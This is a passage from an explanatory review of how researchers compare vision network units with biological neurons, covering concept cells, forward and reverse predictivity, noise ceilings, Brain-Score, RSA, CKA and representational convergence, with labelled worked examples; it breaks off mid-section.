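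For many neurons, the 20 images varied in only part of the receptive field. That part could contain any piece of a certain texture, but the rest of the field needed a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this by building new images with the same structure, which produced 86% of the response to the original 20. Images with texture throughout produced only 31%. In about three quarters of neurons, the textured part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part.

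They also took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with different gratings. According to the digital twin, 99.1% of neurons responded most to an image that contained a boundary, while most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

InceptionV1 and the mice match only at the level of a verbal description, "high frequencies on one side, low on the other". The two studies used different stimuli, so there are no tuning curves to compare directly. InceptionV1's low-frequency group is mostly insensitive to orientation, while the mouse neurons require a particular pattern on the low-frequency side. Also, 21.6% of the mouse neurons preferred a boundary where only the orientation changed, which InceptionV1's two groups could hardly detect.

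Ding and colleagues used a map of synapses in mouse V1 to show that neurons that respond to more varied images tend to receive input from neurons that respond to less varied ones. This is a kind of hierarchy, but it is not evidence that the neurons are wired to combine high- and low-frequency inputs as InceptionV1 does. Mice may also be a poor guide to human vision. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues contrast mouse V1 neurons, whose orientation tuning varies across the receptive field, with the simpler receptive fields of primates.

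### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that fired for particular people. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page, describes one that responded to pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to her written name, but not to other famous actors. Neurons like this are now called concept cells.

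In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared this neuron with a unit in the next-to-last layer of a version of CLIP. The unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider", so it shares the concept cell's most striking property, its tolerance for changes of format. An InceptionV1 unit for people, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

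The likeness is weaker in other respects. The CLIP unit also responds to real spiders and spider-themed icons, so it covers a theme rather than a person. Goh and colleagues found no exact equivalent of another famous concept cell, for Jennifer Aniston, but they found a unit for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. Researchers can show a patient only a small number of pictures, so concept cells may also be broader than their nicknames suggest. Quiroga's group called the coding "sparse but not 'grandmother-cell'" in the title of a later paper. A grandmother cell is a neuron that stands for one person and nothing else.

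Concept cells and CLIP's neurons also have different origins and probably different functions. Another of Quiroga's titles calls concept cells the building blocks of declarative memory, the kind that people can put into words. CLIP has no memories of particular occasions, and its training on captions directly rewards treating a picture of a spider and the word "spider" alike. Attaching a written label to an object can make CLIP identify the object as the thing named on the label, a mistake that people who can read would rarely make.

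### Monkey neurons described in words

Software can write descriptions of biological neurons in much the same way as it labels artificial units. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, did this for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques, using digital twins in place of the animals:

1. The twin predicts a neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the software picks the 15 strongest and, for neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, the 15 weakest.
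2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, writes a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Gemini reads the captions and describes what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
4. It turns each description into 15 prompts, and an image generator draws them.
5. The software tries each new image at different rotations and slightly different sizes and positions, and keeps the version with the most extreme predicted response.

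One V4 neuron's description was of glossy, dark, round, eye-like shapes with a bright highlight. Descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned oriented edges, stripe width and contrast, as physiologists would expect, though the instructions had asked Gemini to note orientation and size. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best generated image reached each level, with random photographs put through the same search for comparison:

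| Predicted response | V4 | V4, random | V1 | V1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| Above 99% of photographs | 84.4% | 0% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| Among the lowest 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the descriptions and the random photographs is large, so the descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but it is less clear how precise they are. To reach the top 5%, an image only has to match the weakest of the 60,000 photographs in that group, whereas the description came from the top 15. For V1, the search over rotations is a bigger problem. If a description said "horizontal edges" and the neuron preferred vertical ones, the software would turn the picture until it fitted. The test therefore cannot check the orientation in a description, which is the property V1 neurons are best known for. A stricter control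 would use images generated from another neuron's description.

The digital twins raise a further doubt. The V4 twin predicts each neuron's response with a weighted sum of units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so the descriptions are, strictly speaking, of mixtures of artificial units. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, which excluded almost half of the recorded V4 neurons. They acknowledge that the captioning model, the image generator and the twin may agree because they all learned from similar photographs. They call testing the images in living animals an essential next step.

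### Same curve, different mechanism

Even a perfect match between two tuning curves says little about wiring. For example, a network that squares its input and takes the square root would match the earlier two-unit edge detector exactly:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = √(x²)

No stimulus could distinguish these two mechanisms. Similar tuning also occurs despite different wiring in a real network, AlexNet. Some of its units have V4-like tuning, although V4 receives feedback from higher areas and AlexNet has no feedback from later layers to earlier ones.

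Most of the matches in these studies are also limited to the properties that the experimenters varied. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s), where s measures how well an outline fits its preferred curve, and a unit computes ReLU(s + c), where c measures the amount of orange. On white shapes c is always zero, so the two tuning curves are identical. Their responses could differ greatly on a photograph that contains orange, such as one of a goldfish bowl.

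Pospisil and colleagues list several more properties that physiologists have measured in V4 and that units could be tested for. Curvature-tuned neurons in V4 keep their preferences to some extent when a shape changes size or colour, or when something covers part of it. They also respond less to contours that arise only because one object overlaps another. A unit that passed all these tests would be a much better candidate for a model of a V4 neuron than one tested only with white shapes. But researchers can only test for properties they have thought of, and nobody had thought to look for high-low frequency detectors until they were found in InceptionV1.

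## Predicting neurons from units, and units from neurons

A tuning curve compares a unit and a neuron on one property that an experimenter chose. More commonly, researchers avoid choosing a property by showing the same photographs to an animal and a network, then measuring how well the network's activations predict each neuron's responses to photographs left out of the fitting. When people call a network "brain-like", they often mean that it scores well on this measure, called forward predictivity.

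### A weighted sum for every neuron

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record each neuron's responses to a large set of images, averaging over repeats.
2. Run the network on the same images and store the activations of one layer.
3. On most of the images, find the weighted sum of activations that best matches the neuron.
4. Use that weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
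5. Correct the correlation for noise, then take the average or median over neurons.

The third step needs some care, because a layer can have far more activations than there are images. With 100,000 activations and 3,000 images, countless weighted sums would fit those images perfectly, and most would fail on new ones. Ridge regression gets around this by penalising large weights. For each neuron it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

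Σ (y − w·z − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here y is the neuron's response to an image, z is the list of activations for that image, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first sum runs over the images used for fitting. The weights w are fitted for the comparison, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

With a single unit, the effect of the penalty is easy to see. Suppose that on three images the unit's activations are −1, 0 and 1 relative to its average, and the neuron's responses are −2, 0 and 2 relative to its own. The solution is

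w = Σzy ÷ (Σz² + α) = 4 ÷ (2 + α)

With α = 0 the weight is 2, which fits perfectly, and with α = 2 it shrinks to 1. The penalty makes the fit worse here only because the data are clean. With noisy recordings and thousands of units, it limits the weight on units that match the noise by chance. Researchers choose α by testing many values on images left out of the fit. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which compared 162 networks with IT recordings from two macaques, tried 20 values between 0.01 and a million.

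Researchers also have to choose which layer to compare with each brain area. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested the candidate layers on the training images and kept the one that best predicted each area. This common practice assumes that each area corresponds to one layer, which *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* questions. Modern networks have many more layers than the ventral stream has areas, so the neurons in one area could correspond to units in several layers.

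### Correcting for noise

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict a recording exactly. The best score any model could reach is the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers split the repeats into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Each half contains only half the data, so they adjust the result upwards with a standard formula:

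reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.47, the reliability of the full average is 0.94 ÷ 1.47, or 0.64. Now suppose that a model's predictions correlate with this neuron's recorded responses at 0.48. The model's reliability is 1, because the same image always produces the same activations. The corrected correlation is

0.48 ÷ √(0.64 × 1) = 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6

Squaring 0.6 gives 0.36, so the model explains 36% of the explainable variance, which is the part of the neuron's variation that would recur if the experiment were repeated. Without the correction, the figure would be 23%.

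Feather and colleagues give the full argument for the square root. Two sets of recordings share the neuron's true response but have independent noise, so the correlation between them is roughly the square of one set's correlation with the true response. If the correlation between the sets, called the reliability, is 0.64, each set correlates with the true response at 0.8. A perfect model would predict the true response, so its predictions would also correlate with each set at 0.8.

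Feather and colleagues also correct for error in the fitted weights, which the simple version leaves out. The weights come from noisy recordings, so repeating the experiment would give slightly different ones. To correct for this, they fit the weights separately to each half of the data, correlate the two sets of predictions, and put that correlation under the square root in place of the 1.

No correction works for a very noisy neuron. If its reliability is 0.04, the divisor is 0.2 and a chance correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.5, so researchers leave such neurons out. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used a reliability cut-off of 0.3, which 157 of one monkey's 320 IT channels and 141 of the other's 256 passed. The median noise ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83. Each channel records a small group of neurons, so the study's scores describe the more reliable half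 of the recorded groups.

### From Yamins to Brain-Score

Yamins and colleagues made forward predictivity a central method in 2014, when they reported that a network trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in IT well. According to Linsley and colleagues, a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped V4 and IT. Networks trained without labels later predicted neurons well too, so the explanation is now less clear.

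Another study from 2014, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, predicted IT responses both from neural networks and from recordings in V4. AlexNet and two other networks of the time did about as well as the V4 recordings. That was impressive because V4 supplies much of IT's input, although the electrodes sampled only a small part of V4.

In 2018 Brain-Score turned the method into a public competition. Anyone can submit a network, and the site ranks it on private data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes how the neural scores are calculated. The software reduces each layer's activations to 300 numbers per image, then uses partial least squares, a relative of ridge regression, to fit a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts each neuron's response. The score is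 the median correlation on new images over all the neurons in an area.

### Many networks with similar scores

Rankings are most useful when the scores are far apart, but the scores are often close. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that networks of varied designs all predicted human IT well after training and fitting. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Conwell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) found that very different architectures could achieve similar scores, and that the variety of images a network had learned from was the most consistent influence.

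Networks that recognise objects better may also no longer predict neurons better. On the Brain-Score benchmark, the match with IT declined once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At the peak, the best networks explained about half the variance. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in a second set of recordings, from monkeys that looked at different points in natural images. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and larger training sets went with better prediction, but nothing they examined, including the number of parameters and the type of architecture, explained the differences in prediction among the more accurate ones. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks recognise objects with features that primates do not use.

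Gokce and colleagues found a plateau instead of a decline. They tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from macaques and fMRI from people, as well as measurements of the brain's electrical and magnetic fields from outside the head. Scores rose with the amount of computation used in training and then levelled off. In simplified form, their curve is

S = E − A ÷ Xᶜ

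where S is the score, X is the amount of training, E is the level that the score approaches, and A and c are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of E = 0.6, A = 0.4 and c = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Amount of training, X | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Each sixteenfold increase in training halves the remaining distance to 0.6, and no amount of training gets past it.

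The difference between a plateau and a decline may come from how the two studies chose and ordered their networks. Gokce and colleagues mainly used networks that varied systematically in size and training data. Linsley and colleagues compared public networks by accuracy. The most accurate public networks tend to differ from older ones in several ways, so something other than accuracy could have lowered their scores. But neither study gives much reason to expect that training larger networks on more photographs will by itself produce much better models of IT.

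Gokce and colleagues found that adding training images helped more than adding parameters. Architecture made a large difference only when there was little training. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain, scored well early on, while vision transformers started badly but eventually caught up with or overtook it. Training a network partly on brain recordings brought moderate gains on most datasets, with no clear sign of levelling off.

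The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weighted sum, which does not change the network. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of recordings by a given factor. The eight datasets ranged from 135 images to 70,000. A network's score therefore depends partly on how much data the experimenters had, so comparing scores from different datasets can be misleading.

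### What a weighted sum can hide

Suppose 50 of a layer's 1,000 units behave like IT neurons and the other 950 respond to things that no IT neuron responds to. Ridge regression can put nearly all the weight on the 50, so with enough images, this layer will score about as well as one that contains only those 50.

A weighted sum of units can also match a neuron that no single unit matches. If unit A responds to edges plus redness and unit B responds to redness alone, A − B predicts a neuron that responds only to edges. Allowing such sums is reasonable because superposition and rotation can spread one feature over many units, but it means that a high score does not show that any unit resembles any neuron. Dipani and Ratan Murty could remove all the category-selective units from a layer and still predict the brain's category-selective areas, probably because the regression could recover much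 of the same information from other units.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, looked at which parts of a brain's response a model predicts. They used fMRI data from eight people who had each viewed the same 515 photographs several times, and analysed areas from V1 to V4. An area's response to an image is a pattern over its voxels, and some directions in the space of patterns are much more repeatable than others. Three directions carried 88.6% of the total weight in their measure of repeatability. For each direction u, they calculated how fully a model's predictions covered it:

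coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the response patterns the model can predict. The coverage is 1 if u lies entirely within those patterns and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them. Two models can get the same overall score while predicting different things, for example if an area has two equally repeatable directions and one model covers only the first and the other only the second. Nakamura and colleagues found similar cases, in which a trained network and one with random weights had nearly equal accuracy but covered the directions differently. When they used another person's brain to make the predictions, coverage averaged 0.96 for the most repeatable direction and 0.87 over the first ten.

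Höfling and colleagues devised a different test, based on how brain areas relate to one another. They compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, was the best overall. But for most areas, several other networks were effectively tied with the best one, with average scores inside its 95% confidence interval. Versions of CLIP and a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes were also among the best overall, although these networks have little in common.

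To separate such networks, Höfling and colleagues compared each area with every other area as well as with its counterpart. V1 in one person's brain matches V1 in another's best, V2 somewhat less well, and later areas less still. A model of V1 ought to show the same pattern. With invented scores:

| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
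| Layer of network A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Layer of network B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.27 |

The two networks would tie in a ranking based on V1 alone, although B's layer matches IT as well as it matches V1 and so is not specifically a model of V1.

These patterns were very stable from person to person in the real data, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them, and networks that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply. Höfling and colleagues relied mainly on a measure that compares the geometry of whole populations for this analysis, because linear prediction had already reached its limit on almost every area. They conclude that an ordinary alignment score may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claiming a network and the brain perform similar computations requires stronger evidence.

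### Turning the prediction around

Predicting units from neurons reveals the units that forward predictivity leaves out. Here, a weighted sum of the recorded neurons predicts each unit in the layer. In the layer with 1,000 units, the neurons would ideally predict the 50 brain-like units perfectly and the other 950 not at all, explaining 5% of the variance on average. In the example with edges and redness, the neuron carries no information about redness. If edges and redness vary equally and independently, the neuron explains half the variance of unit A and none of unit B's, an average of 25%, even though the two units together predict the neuron perfectly.

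Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto developed this test, which they call reverse predictivity. Their 2025 preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*, reports that networks that explained about 50% of the variance in macaque IT often contained units that the neurons could not predict. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on 25 March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the main set of 1,320 images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

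Muzellec and Kar also used one monkey's neurons to predict another's. The predictions worked about equally well in both directions, which the two researchers take as evidence that the asymmetry between networks and monkeys reflects a real difference in what each represents.

Another possible explanation is that the experimenters recorded from too few neurons. They have the activations of an entire layer but only a sample of the cells in IT. A feature in both the layer and the brain could therefore look unique to the network because no electrode was near the right cells. The monkey-to-monkey result does not rule this out by itself, because both sides of that comparison are small samples, and missing neurons should lower the scores in both directions about equally. A fairer comparison would sample as few units as neurons, or track how reverse predictivity grows as researchers add neurons.

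Behaviour provides some further evidence. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) describe recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques that were telling pairs of objects apart, along with results from 80 people. They compared the 10% of units that best matched IT with the 10% that matched it worst. In AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet and a vision transformer, the best units were better at predicting which discriminations people and monkeys would find easy or hard. This link with behaviour would be less expected if electrode placement alone determined which units the neurons could predict. But the link could have a simpler cause, since a unit that separates bears from chairs very clearly would probably be both easy to predict from IT and useful for predicting behaviour.

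Muzellec and Kar call units that neurons predict well "common" and the others "unique". A unique unit may still be useful to the network. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dogs, and a unit that helps tell breeds apart would have an obvious function in a network trained on it but might have no counterpart in a macaque. Such a unit still counts against the network as a model of IT, but forward predictivity would not reveal it.

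*Reverse Predictivity* reports that the asymmetry depends on how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy, on what the network learned to do, and on whether training made it resistant to small image changes designed to fool it. The animal's task may also matter. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* recorded from two macaques while they looked passively at the 1,320 images and again while they identified the objects. The 38 networks, all built for recognising objects, matched IT worse during the task, although the researchers had expected a better match.

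### An attempt to reduce the asymmetry

If unique units are the problem, training a network to use fewer dimensions might help. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this with a ResNet-50. They trained it without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

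They controlled how quickly the variance in one layer falls off from its largest component to its smaller ones:

variance of component i ∝ 1 ÷ iᶜ

With c = 0.5, the tenth component has about a third of the variance of the first. With c = 1 it has a tenth, and with c = 1.5 about 3%, so a higher c concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. Studies of visual cortex have reported values near 1. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for the distance between the layer's c and a chosen target:

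loss = ordinary loss + λ × |c − target|

They then tested the networks on recordings from 168 IT sites and 3,200 images, none of which they had used in training. In the networks with the highest c, reverse predictivity was 29%, compared with 12% in the ordinary network. Forward predictivity (F) fell while reverse predictivity (R) rose, so they combined the two in a score that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

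bidirectional score = 2FR ÷ (F + R)

This score is low if either direction is low. For example, 50% forward and 12% reverse give about 19%, whereas their ordinary average is 31%. With the penalty, the bidirectional score rose from about 20% to 31%.

The loss of forward predictivity may be considerable for a model of IT, although Kostousov and colleagues describe it as modest. If the 29% and the 31% describe the same networks, the formula puts forward predictivity at about 33% after the change, and the corresponding figures for the ordinary network imply that it started above 40%. Kostousov and colleagues also found that, among the fifth of units that neurons predicted best, forward and reverse predictivity became nearly equal at intermediate values of c. At the highest values, reverse predictivity for these units was 45% and forward predictivity was 37%.

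The experiment shows that training can change the asymmetry, but it is weaker evidence that the network became more like a brain. Removing dimensions from a layer may make the layer easier to predict from the neurons, because there is less to predict. In the extreme case, a layer whose units all copied one brain-like feature would have perfect reverse predictivity and explain very little of IT. The largest gains also occurred at values of c between 1.2 and 1.6, which are higher than those reported for visual cortex. It would help to know whether the penalty mainly removed the unique features or reduced the number of features of every kind.

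### One animal as the standard for another

A noise ceiling is the score of a model that predicts everything repeatable about a particular neuron. Predictions from the neurons of another animal of the same species would not reach that score either, because individual brains differ. *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2025) measured these differences in eight macaques that viewed the same 640 images. Weighted sums of one monkey's IT neurons explained about 60% of the variance in another's, even after an adjustment for the limited number of neurons. The 50% that *Reverse Predictivity* reports for networks looks much better compared with this 60% than with the noise ceiling, although the two figures come from different experiments.

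Feather and colleagues argue that the similarity between animals should set the standard for models. In their NeuroAI Turing Test, researchers calculate the similarity between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal, using the same measure and noise correction. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of scores. They estimate that networks already reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals in common tests based on macaque IT and human fMRI. They conclude that the field needs harder tests more than small improvements on the old ones.

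A model can also pass because the data were poor. With few images or noisy recordings, one animal predicts another badly, so the standard is easy to reach. A model can also do better than another animal, as the best networks did on Höfling and colleagues' videos. Feather and colleagues suggest that such a model may resemble an average brain, which can be closer to each individual than the individuals are to one another. The same networks often failed the test of patterns across areas, so a model can match another brain's score in one area and still differ greatly elsewhere.

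Comparing animals with each other can also settle how flexible the mapping should be. Critics of linear regression say it is too flexible to distinguish a good model from a bad one. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal from another as accurately as possible. It is unreasonable to require each neuron in a mouse to match a single unit in a network if one-to-one matching fails between two mice.

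They tried several kinds of mapping on recordings from 31 mice and on human fMRI. A strict method that pairs individual neurons or voxels did badly at predicting one individual from another. It was also worse at telling brain areas apart, because it often failed to match the same area across two individuals. In the human data, ridge regression did best at both tasks. This is good evidence against the charge that ridge regression is too flexible, at least for fMRI.

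In the mice, a mapping that allowed for the neurons' activation function predicted slightly better. The reason is easy to see with ReLU. Suppose that a cell in one mouse computes ReLU(x) and its counterpart in another mouse computes ReLU(x − 1):

| x | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second cell | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No straight-line function converts the first row of responses into the second, but the inputs to the two cells differ only by a constant. Thobani and colleagues therefore approximately undo the activation function, fit a weighted sum, and apply the activation function again.

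Any animal's neurons can serve as either the predictor or the target in such a comparison, so they argue that a model's units should too. Predicting in both directions separated models that forward prediction alone could not. One example is a family of networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, where training encourages neighbours to respond alike. Ridge regression in the forward direction barely distinguished them from networks without this arrangement, but the differences were large in the reverse direction, where networks with a moderate preference for similar neighbours scored as the most brain-like.

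This supports Muzellec and Kar's case for testing both directions, with different data and for a different reason. It also has the same weakness, since Thobani and colleagues leave for future work how a limited sample of neurons affects predictions from the brain to the model. fMRI covers a whole area, which avoids gaps between electrodes, but it could still miss a feature that only a few of a voxel's many cells carry.

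## Comparing whole populations, single units and learned directions

Predicting neurons' responses from a network's units requires fitting a separate set of weights for each neuron, and those weights can hide differences between the network and the brain. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, needs no fitting in its basic form. Researchers measure how similarly each system responds to the two images in each pair, then check whether the same pairs are similar in both systems. Because RSA doesn't require matching units to neurons, it works as well for comparing a network with an fMRI scan as for comparing a macaque with a person.

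### Distances between images

The procedure has three steps:

1. Show the same images to both systems and record the responses.
2. In each system, calculate the distance between the responses to every pair of images.
3. List the distances in the same order for both systems and correlate the two lists.

If aᵢₖ is unit k's activation for image i, a simple distance between images i and j is

d(i, j) = √Σ (aᵢₖ − aⱼₖ)²

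where the sum runs over all the units. Researchers often use rank correlation in the third step, so that only the order of the distances matters. With invented numbers:

| Pair of images | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 0.2 |
| Dog and teapot | 4 | 0.9 |
| Wolf and teapot | 5 | 0.8 |

The ranks are 1, 2, 3 in the brain and 1, 3, 2 in the network, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.

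Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019, is a close relative. It starts from a table X with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives a table K of the similarity between every two images. With Y and L as the same tables for the second system:

K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ

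CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two similarity tables are identical up to scale. It is 0 only if no unit in one system correlates with any unit in the other.

### One geometry, many sets of units

Both measures ignore which unit does what. Suppose that two units, A and B, respond to a face with (1, 0) and to a house with (0, 1), and that someone then turns the axes by 45 degrees:

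| Image | A | B | A after the turn | B after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| House | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The distance between the two images is 1.41 before and after. But A began as a face detector and B as a house detector, and after the turn B responds equally to both. (If activations cannot be negative, adding 0.71 to A's outputs solves the problem without changing the distance.) The same holds for any number of units. Turning the axes multiplies X by a rotation Q, and

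(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because QQᵀ is the identity. The similarity table stays the same, and so does the CKA score.

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Many of the original filters were clear edge detectors, but hardly any remained after the rotation. The two sets would still be identical under CKA. A perfect score on either measure is therefore possible even if no unit resembles a neuron.

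Whether this matters depends on how later neurons read the activity. A cell with input from the whole population could read any direction equally easily. But Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) point out in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* that real neurons receive input from only a small subset of the cells in an earlier area. These neurons can read a feature more easily when a few cells carry it than when it is spread over thousands.

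### Right features, wrong proportions

In 2014, the year of Yamins and colleagues' work on prediction, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RSA to compare deep networks with IT. Their study was among the first to find that a network's similarity to the ventral stream changes from layer to layer. They also combined several tables of distances, weighting each one differently, an idea that later studies developed.

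Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much this reweighting contributes. They used fMRI responses from 24 people to 62 pictures (1,891 pairs) to compare human IT with nine networks. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers, and the study included a trained and a randomly weighted version of each. Without reweighting, training helped surprisingly little, as only five of the nine networks had any layer that matched IT significantly better after training.

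One possible reason is that the networks had the right features in the wrong proportions. Two networks can both detect edges at every orientation, but if one devotes most of its units to vertical edges, the distances between images will differ. Storrs and colleagues therefore reduced each layer to its 100 main directions of variation and gave each direction its own weight. They tested the result on images and people that they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the average share of the explainable variance that a whole network accounted for:

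| | Original proportions | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

After training and reweighting, the nine architectures differed no more than people did. Three of them predicted the distances in a person's IT about as well as other people's brains could. The match between early layers and V1, and between later layers and IT, also depended on the reweighting. Before reweighting, the best layer for IT was no deeper than the best layer for V1. Afterwards, the best layer for IT was 70% of the way through the network, and the best layer for V1 was 48% of the way through.

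Training clearly produced useful features, since reweighting random ones achieved much less. But reweighting gives up the main attraction of RSA, that it requires no fitting. Like regression, reweighting can also give a high score to a layer that contains some brain-like features among many others.

RSA with the original proportions has the opposite problem, because a feature that varies ten times as much as another counts a hundred times as much in the squared distance. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how complex a feature is and how common it is in the training data, so a feature can be important to a network's answers and still barely affect the distances.

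The choice of images can also make RSA scores misleading. Suppose every animal in an image set stands on grass and every tool lies on a white bench. One system responds only to animals and the other only to green. Both give a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between groups, so their RSA score is perfect even though they detect different things. A single photograph of a dog on a white bench would reveal the difference. Storrs and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, but about a third of the pictures were human faces, so any property that faces share could have raised the scores.

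### Do good networks converge?

Very different networks often score about the same in comparisons with the brain. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation, because only one geometry fits a dense enough sample of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and speculated that the visual cortex is another example. Mineault (2026) writes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that if they were exactly right, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve, because the best networks would end up representing images as the brain does.

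*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* measures how far vision networks converge. For each of 162 networks, the researchers built a table of the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects and split it into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a value of zero or more on every dimension, and a dimension might be high for animals or for red things. They then matched dimensions between every pair of networks and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on a single network typically agreed at about 0.84.

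People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in macaque IT cortex and people's judgements of similarity. Architecture, training data, size and accuracy did not explain why some dimensions were more universal than others.

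Networks therefore share some dimensions, and these seem relevant to biological vision. But the dimensions peculiar to one network contributed about as much to its similarity table as the universal ones did, so a great deal does not converge. The study also mentions work in which a network's width and depth inflated the similarity scores. After allowing for that, the networks were similar mainly in which images were close neighbours.

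Mineault treats convergence as the default and lists exceptions in the visual cortex that need explaining. One is that networks have not become much better at predicting IT in ten years, even though training on more data continues to make their behaviour more human-like.

Muzellec and Kar found that neurons predict units less well than units predict neurons, which suggests that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. Mineault suggests that this is because networks are less constrained and pick up many brittle features. In support of this, Muzellec and Kar found that neurons predict units better in robust networks, which are trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them.

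This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's 2025 finding that networks and brains share a small number of universal dimensions. Mineault thinks both can be true, because Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a layer has 10 shared directions, each with a variance of 9, and 100 private ones, each with a variance of 0.1. The shared directions then account for 90% of the average squared distance between images, so an RSA score will be high. But if neurons predict the shared directions perfectly and the private ones not at all, a score that counts every direction equally will be about 9%.

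The explanation is plausible, but it would work best if model-specific dimensions were mostly weak. The 162-network study found model-specific dimensions that were as important to the similarities as universal ones, so weak variance is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Mineault also discusses the rate at which variance falls from the largest component to the smaller ones, which Kostousov and colleagues adjusted in their networks. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues measured an exponent close to 1 for this decline in mouse V1, and later work found a similar value in macaque V1. According to Stringer and colleagues, a lower exponent would stop the responses from changing smoothly as the image changes, and a higher one would reduce how much information the neurons could carry. On this view, the brain's geometry is a compromise between smoothness and information that training a network only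 to label photographs is less likely to produce.

### Pairing units with neurons

To find out whether single units match, researchers need a measure that changes when the axes turn. The simplest pairs every unit in one system with a different unit in the other and averages the correlations:

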